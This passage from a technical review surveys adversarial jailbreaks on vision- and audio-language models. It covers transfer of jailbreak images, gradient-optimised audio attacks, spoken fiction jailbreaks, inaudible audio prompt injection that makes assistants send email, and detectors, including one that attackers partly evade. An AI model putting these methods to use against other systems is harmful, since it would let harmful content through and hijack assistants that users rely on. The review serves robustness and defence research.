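FORCE's modest gains also raise some doubt that fragile features are the main obstacle, since correcting them should then have helped more. Yet Zhang, Hu and colleagues later measured FORCE at 66% and 75% on two newer open models, using a newer source model. Either the choice of source and target models matters a great deal, or the two groups' tests were very different.

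Schaeffer and colleagues had suggested a related reason why image attacks fail to transfer, which is that an image gives the search too much freedom. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, while the number of possible images of 512 by 512 pixels has about 1.9 million digits. Among so many images, a search can easily find one that exploits a quirk of a single model, or even of eight models at once.

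### What the newer image attacks imply

Cui and colleagues showed in 2026 that a better search on one source model improves transfer, so mismatched projectors don't make transfer impossible. They optimised universal images on Qwen2-VL-7B and removed parts of their method in turn. The table gives success rates in per cent on AdvBench requests to four other models. In every version, they also told the model how to begin its reply.

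| Version | Qwen-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA-1.6 | GLM-4.1V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no optimised image | 10.4 | 0.4 | 91.2 | 2.1 |
| Image without constraints | 27.7 | 2.3 | 80.0 | 9.4 |
| Constrained image, exact target wording | 51.5 | 2.9 | 88.9 | 17.3 |
| Constrained image, target meaning | 71.9 | 35.8 | 92.9 | 30.0 |

The LLaVA-1.6 result is uninformative here because the instruction alone was enough. On the other three models, transfer rose sharply when the search changed but the source and projectors stayed the same. This is good evidence that overfitting to the source causes much of the failure to transfer. Asking for the target's meaning instead of its exact words also made the loss vary more smoothly from one image to the next, which fits Lin and colleagues' point about fragility.

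The evidence on commercial models is more limited. The average success rate on three small commercial models was 32.3%, compared with 20.0% for plain requests. Cui and colleagues didn't test the instruction alone on these models.

Cui and colleagues argue that the letter-like shapes in their constrained images transfer because vision-language models generally learn to read text and recognise patterns. This would also fit the alignment explanation, because developers train every projector to pass on what an image shows. Recognisable content should therefore reach different language models with a similar meaning, even if the vectors differ, while meaningless noise may not have a similar effect on each model.

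Attacks that make a model misdescribe an image fit this reading too. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered images until three open vision encoders produced features close to those of a different picture. Ten commercial models, which the attack never queried, then described the altered image much like the other picture 77.1% of the time on average. Using a similarity measure that ignores rotations, Nie and colleagues also found that the source encoder and the encoder of one target, InternVL-3.5, were more alike at some earlier layers than at the last. Their method includes using several late layers instead of only the last, and it did better than earlier attacks on all ten models.

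These models' private projectors evidently didn't protect them. The attack changed what the image appeared to show, and the projectors passed that change on. Such attacks can affect safety without a jailbreak. When Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 to flag unsafe images, it flagged 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the altered ones.

The success of Zhang, Hu and colleagues' jailbreak images on GPT-5.6 doesn't favour either explanation. Their search used feedback from each target's own replies, so it could have got past a mismatch between representations by trial and error.

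Text attacks also vary in how well they transfer. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks in which the model plays a character transfer far more often than requests written in a cipher. Both are text, so the type of input can't explain the difference. They propose that natural-language attacks use representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of particular models. Whether an attack uses something that two models have both learned may therefore matter more than whether it is text or an image.

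If so, transfer could become easier as models improve. Some researchers expect the representations of larger models to converge, and the 2025 version of this hypothesis includes the risk that a single internal attack might then work on many models. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) found that no linear transformation aligns existing vision and language representations, which is a reason to doubt full convergence. They argue that the mismatch comes from the data and will persist at any scale. But they compared vision with language, so two vision encoders could still become more alike.

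## Adversarial audio

Like an image, a sound recording is a long list of numbers that an attacker can adjust in tiny steps. Speech also carries words and a tone of voice, so an attacker can try persuasion as well as noise. Which attacks work depends on how the system passes speech to the language model.

### Two ways to take in speech

A cascaded system transcribes speech with a separate speech recogniser and gives the text to an ordinary language model. In an end-to-end system, an audio encoder turns the sound into vectors, which the language model processes alongside any text, so there is no transcript. Some end-to-end models also replace each vector with the nearest entry in a fixed list of audio tokens, much as Chameleon does with images.

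An attack on a cascaded system has to survive transcription. In *AudioJailbreak*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) used a speech synthesiser to read text jailbreaks aloud. Jailbreaks in ordinary prose still worked on a cascaded system, but GCG suffixes didn't, because a synthesiser can't pronounce their punctuation and a recogniser loses their invented words. An attacker can also add noise that makes the recogniser transcribe harmless speech as a jailbreak, but the language model still receives text, which a provider can filter.

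On end-to-end models, the read-aloud jailbreaks succeeded 9.1% of the time on average, compared with 42.7% for the written versions on text models. Many were too long, since encoders such as Whisper accept at most 30 seconds of sound. But attackers can optimise the sound itself against an end-to-end model, and the model can also respond to tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

### A sound in place of a suffix

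Chen, Song and colleagues modelled one of their attacks on GCG. They left the user's spoken request unchanged and played an optimised sound after it, like a text suffix. Optimising the sound on several requests can also make it universal. On Qwen-Audio, an open model, sounds optimised on five requests at a time worked on more than 70% of new requests, while sounds optimised on a single request almost never did.

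In these tests, the researchers tried to make the model give an innocent user a fixed, rude refusal. This is much easier than obtaining harmful content, and half a second of added sound was enough. For harmful requests, they altered the recording of the request itself, because adding a sound worked less well and took more computation.

### Optimising a recording

A speech recording typically has 16,000 air-pressure readings per second, so five seconds contain 80,000 numbers. The search uses the gradient to adjust all of them at once, as in an image attack, and the loss often includes a penalty for loud changes.

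Some attacks instead change the spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each frequency band is in each short slice of time. The largest Whisper model uses 128 bands and 3,000 slices for 30 seconds of audio. To play the result, an attacker has to turn the grid back into sound, which may weaken the attack.

An audio attack has to work while keeping the change hard to hear and the speech intelligible. These demands conflict because louder noise gives the search more freedom but is easier to notice and can drown out the request. A model that misrecognizes the request may produce the target words and then answer a different question. In an example from *GRM* (Wang, Na and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for a malicious computer script opened with the target words and then explained how to write a film script.

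Researchers often measure how loud the change is by the signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels:

ratio = 10 × log₁₀(power of the speech / power of the change)

At 20 decibels, the speech has 100 times the power of the change.

### Where the gradient is concentrated

Two attacks from 2024 now serve as baselines. SpeechGuard, by Peri and colleagues, alters the whole recording of the request. AdvWave, by Kang, Xu and Li, adds an optimised sound at the end, which is also shaped to resemble everyday background noise. On models with audio tokens, AdvWave searches in two stages because rounding to the nearest token blocks the gradient.

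Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Tokens Suffice*, asked whether an attack needs to change the whole recording. They divided it into the short stretches of sound that the encoder turns into single vectors. On Qwen3-Omni, a model with 30 billion parameters, 16% of these positions accounted for 90% of the squared gradient, added up over the whole search. Their method, Token-Aware Gradient Optimization (TAGO), uses only the strongest positions:

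1. The program computes the gradient for the whole recording.
2. It adds up the squared gradient within each position.
3. It keeps the gradient at a chosen share of positions, such as the top quarter, and sets the rest to zero.
4. It changes the recording only where the gradient is not zero, then repeats the process.

The table shows success rates in per cent on 50 AdvBench requests, each read by two synthetic voices. Language models judged the replies.

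| Attack | Qwen3-Omni | Qwen2.5-Omni | LLaMA-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 49 |
| SpeechGuard | 42 | 49 | 34 |
| AdvWave | 45 | 4 | 68 |
| TAGO, all positions | 87 | 65 | 71 |
| TAGO, top quarter at each step | 86 | 53 | 72 |
| Full search, then only the top quarter kept | 1 | 6 | 51 |

Changing only a quarter of the positions at each step barely lowered the attack's success rate on two models, but lowered it by 12 percentage points on the third. The positions can differ from step to step, so the finished recording may contain changes in more than a quarter of them. Removing changes after a full search made the attack fail.

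Much of TAGO's lead over the older attacks comes from the target response, which TAGO copies from the way each model normally begins its answers. With a standard "Sure, here is" target, success fell from 86% to 71% on Qwen3-Omni, from 53% to 26% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 72% to 48% on LLaMA-Omni. The 26% on Qwen2.5-Omni is no higher than SpeechGuard's rate, and the 48% on LLaMA-Omni is no higher than the rate with no attack. Using fewer positions doesn't explain the lead, since TAGO did at least as well with all of them on two of the three models.

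Using fewer positions doesn't save computation either. The program still computes the full gradient, and on Qwen3-Omni it needed 323 steps on average instead of 257. Those 323 steps still take only about as much computation as 1,000 forward runs, far fewer than a GCG search needs.

The signal-to-noise ratio averaged 20.7 to 22.5 decibels, so the speech had roughly 120 to 180 times the power of the change. This does little to keep the attack secret, because anyone listening would hear the harmful request.

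### Confining the change to some frequencies

Wang and colleagues studied a universal change that an attacker adds to everything the model hears. A user would notice if this spoiled ordinary requests, so their method, gradient-ratio masking, looks for frequency bands that help the attack without disturbing transcription. It scores each band by

score = size of the attack gradient / size of the transcription gradient

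Suppose one band has an attack gradient of 6 and a transcription gradient of 3, while another has 4 and 1. Dividing the first gradient by the second gives scores of 2 and 4, so the method ranks the second band higher although it helps the attack less. Another loss term keeps the encoder's summary of the altered speech close to the original.

The results below are for Qwen2-Audio. Llama Guard 3 judged the replies to 104 harmful requests. The error rate is the share of words Qwen2-Audio got wrong when transcribing ordinary speech.

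| Change to the spectrogram | Attack success, % | Word errors, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.2 | 3.0 |
| Random noise, not optimised | 21.2 | 3.3 |
| 48 bands chosen by score | 92.3 | 3.6 |
| 48 bands chosen at random | 82.7 | 4.1 |
| All 128 bands | 78.9 | 13.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement in transcription came from limiting the number of bands, since 48 random bands did almost as well as those chosen by score. Choosing bands by score mainly made the attack more successful.

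The method averaged 88.5% success on four open models, compared with 17.8% without an attack. Qwen2.5-Omni was an exception to the main finding, because changing 96 of its 128 bands gave only 26% success. The researchers therefore changed all 128, and word errors rose from 6.3% to 16.0%. They added the change directly to the spectrogram inside the model. They converted the altered spectrogram back into sound to measure speech quality, but give no success rates for that sound.

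### Spoken stories instead of noise

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) had a speech synthesiser read written jailbreaks that wrap a request in layers of fiction. It read them in five styles, such as authoritative or friendly, with no optimised noise. On GPT-4o Realtime, a commercial voice model, the text version succeeded on 44.4% of AdvBench requests, a neutral reading on about 48%, and the best of the five styles on 57.9%. Choosing the best style after seeing the results exaggerates the gain somewhat.

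They also added speaking styles to AdvWave, which raised its success rate from 89.0% to 95.0% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 89.6% to 98.3% on Gemini 2.0 Flash. But they used AdvWave's black-box version, in which a language model rewrites the request for up to 30 rounds and a synthesiser reads it aloud. This version used no gradients, with or without the speaking styles, so the comparison doesn't show that speaking style works better than optimised noise.

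The wording seems to matter far more than the voice. When the researchers removed the story and read 300 plain requests in an urgent tone, the success rate rose only from 1.0% to 1.6% on GPT-4o Realtime and from 4.3% to 5.6% on Gemini, a difference of a few requests on each model.

Even so, someone who wants a harmful answer from a commercial voice model has little reason to optimise noise. Chen, Song and colleagues sent GPT-4o-Audio harmful requests that they had optimised on eight open models, and none succeeded. Simple methods also do about as well as optimised ones on open models, where the attacker could use gradients. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an older attack that spells out a sensitive word letter by letter succeeded 90.4% of the time on average, slightly more than gradient-ratio masking. A lenient judge may account for some of that score. It accepted 18 of the 20 replies checked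 from each attack, while three human reviewers accepted an average of 14.3 for spelling and 17.3 for masking.

Results from different studies are hard to compare. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, a 2026 review, notes that studies often use different models, prompts, attack budgets and standards of success, so it is unclear which weaknesses are specific to audio.

Optimisation matters more when the attacker is a third party who has to hide the attack from the user, because the user would hear a spoken story. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, altered recordings that a user might ask an assistant to summarise or identify, injecting prompts meant to make the assistant send an email, for example. Across 13 open models, the average success rate ranged from 79% to 96% depending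 on the kind of misbehaviour, whatever the user had asked.

### Transfer between audio models

Chen, Song and colleagues took harmful requests that had been altered to attack eight open models and tried them on other open models, with ten attempts per request. They left out requests that a model answered without an attack. The share of requests that worked at least once ranged from zero to 100%, but the highest figures are unreliable. All the rates for one target, SALMONN, are multiples of a third, which suggests that only three requests remained. On Qwen2-Audio, where the rates are consistent with a full set of 50 requests, the rate was at most 4% for every source model.

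The universal changes made by Wang and colleagues also lost much of their effect on most other models, although all four of their models use the same Whisper encoder. Changes from Qwen2.5-Omni transferred best, succeeding about 70% of the time on two other models, but word errors on those models rose to 43% and 29%. A change that disrupts speech this badly would be hard to hide in everyday use.

The prompt-injection attack transferred to a larger commercial model. Chen, Wang and colleagues took recordings that had worked on the open model Voxtral Mini and sent them to Voxtral Small, which has the same audio encoder but a different language model. Success ranged from 14% for delivering an exact web link to 65% for making the assistant refuse a request. Schaeffer and colleagues had found that sharing an encoder didn't help jailbreak images transfer, but the attacks' goals differ too much to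 conclude that audio transfers better than images. The higher rates on two other hosted models, up to 98%, are weaker evidence of transfer because Chen and Wang's team had optimised the recordings on open versions of the same models.

In research on speech recognisers, which involve no refusals, transfer also depends on how similar the models are. *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026) reports that speech altered using one Whisper model also caused errors in smaller and larger ones. In *Hearing the Unspoken* (2026), changes developed on another type of recogniser transferred within that type but barely affected Whisper. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) found that inaudible changes did not transfer even between three versions of one noise-removal model.

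A brief search found no study measuring whether optimised noise can make commercial voice models newer than GPT-4o-Audio answer harmful requests. Fang and colleagues tested TAGO only with full access to the model weights.

### Playback and audibility

A loudspeaker and a room distort sound through echoes, background noise and distance, so Chen, Song and colleagues added simulated room echoes during the search. They then played altered harmful requests through a smart speaker and recorded them on a phone two metres away. On Qwen-Audio, 88% of the requests worked in at least one of ten attempts.

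They also played a user's request from one speaker, then the sound that forces a fixed refusal from another. Without the simulated echoes, the sound never worked on Qwen-Audio. With them, a single playback succeeded 66% to 84% of the time at one metre, depending on the model, and 22% to 44% at three metres. Wang and colleagues did not physically test gradient-ratio masking.

An audible change can still hide the attacker's purpose. In a study by Chen, Song and colleagues, 30 listeners recognised 83% of ordinary altered requests as harmful. When the researchers built the attack on music or background sounds instead, listeners reported no instruction in 90% of cases. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes a similar attack hidden in harmless speech, which listeners still understood as the original message. The attack averaged 46% to 75% success on JailbreakBench across five models,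 depending on the judge.

Chen, Wang and colleagues made their changes to the audio resemble the natural echo of a room. The altered speech scored 3.16 for quality on a scale that ends at about 4.5, compared with 2.23 for speech with ordinary added noise that the search had also tried to keep quiet. But they compared the altered speech with an echoing version of the original, so the score excludes any loss of quality from the echo itself.

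### Detecting altered audio

As with images, perplexity filters do little against this noise. Processing the sound works better against some attacks than others. Smoothing the audio cut the success rate of gradient-ratio masking on Qwen2-Audio from 92% to 57%, while random noise had almost no effect.

In tests by Chen, Song and colleagues, Llama Guard 3, which reads the request and reply as text, flagged at least 94% of the successful harmful requests. It also flagged at least half of the failed attempts, often because the reply only repeated the request. It flagged none of the forced refusals, which contain nothing harmful in the usual sense.

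Chen, Wang and colleagues trained a prompt-injection detector on how the model divides its attention between the recording and the user's instructions. It caught 93% of the altered recordings, and 98% of its alarms were correct. If the test contained equal numbers of altered and ordinary recordings, the detector falsely flagged about 2% of the ordinary ones. At that rate, if one recording in 100,000 were an attack, it would raise roughly 2,000 false alarms for each attack it caught. When the attacker made the altered recordings draw less of the model's attention, the detector caught only 69% of them, and the attack's success rate fell by no more than 10 percentage points.

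The search found no test of a detector for jailbreak noise on a large sample of everyday recordings, so the false-alarm rate of such detectors in ordinary use is unknown.
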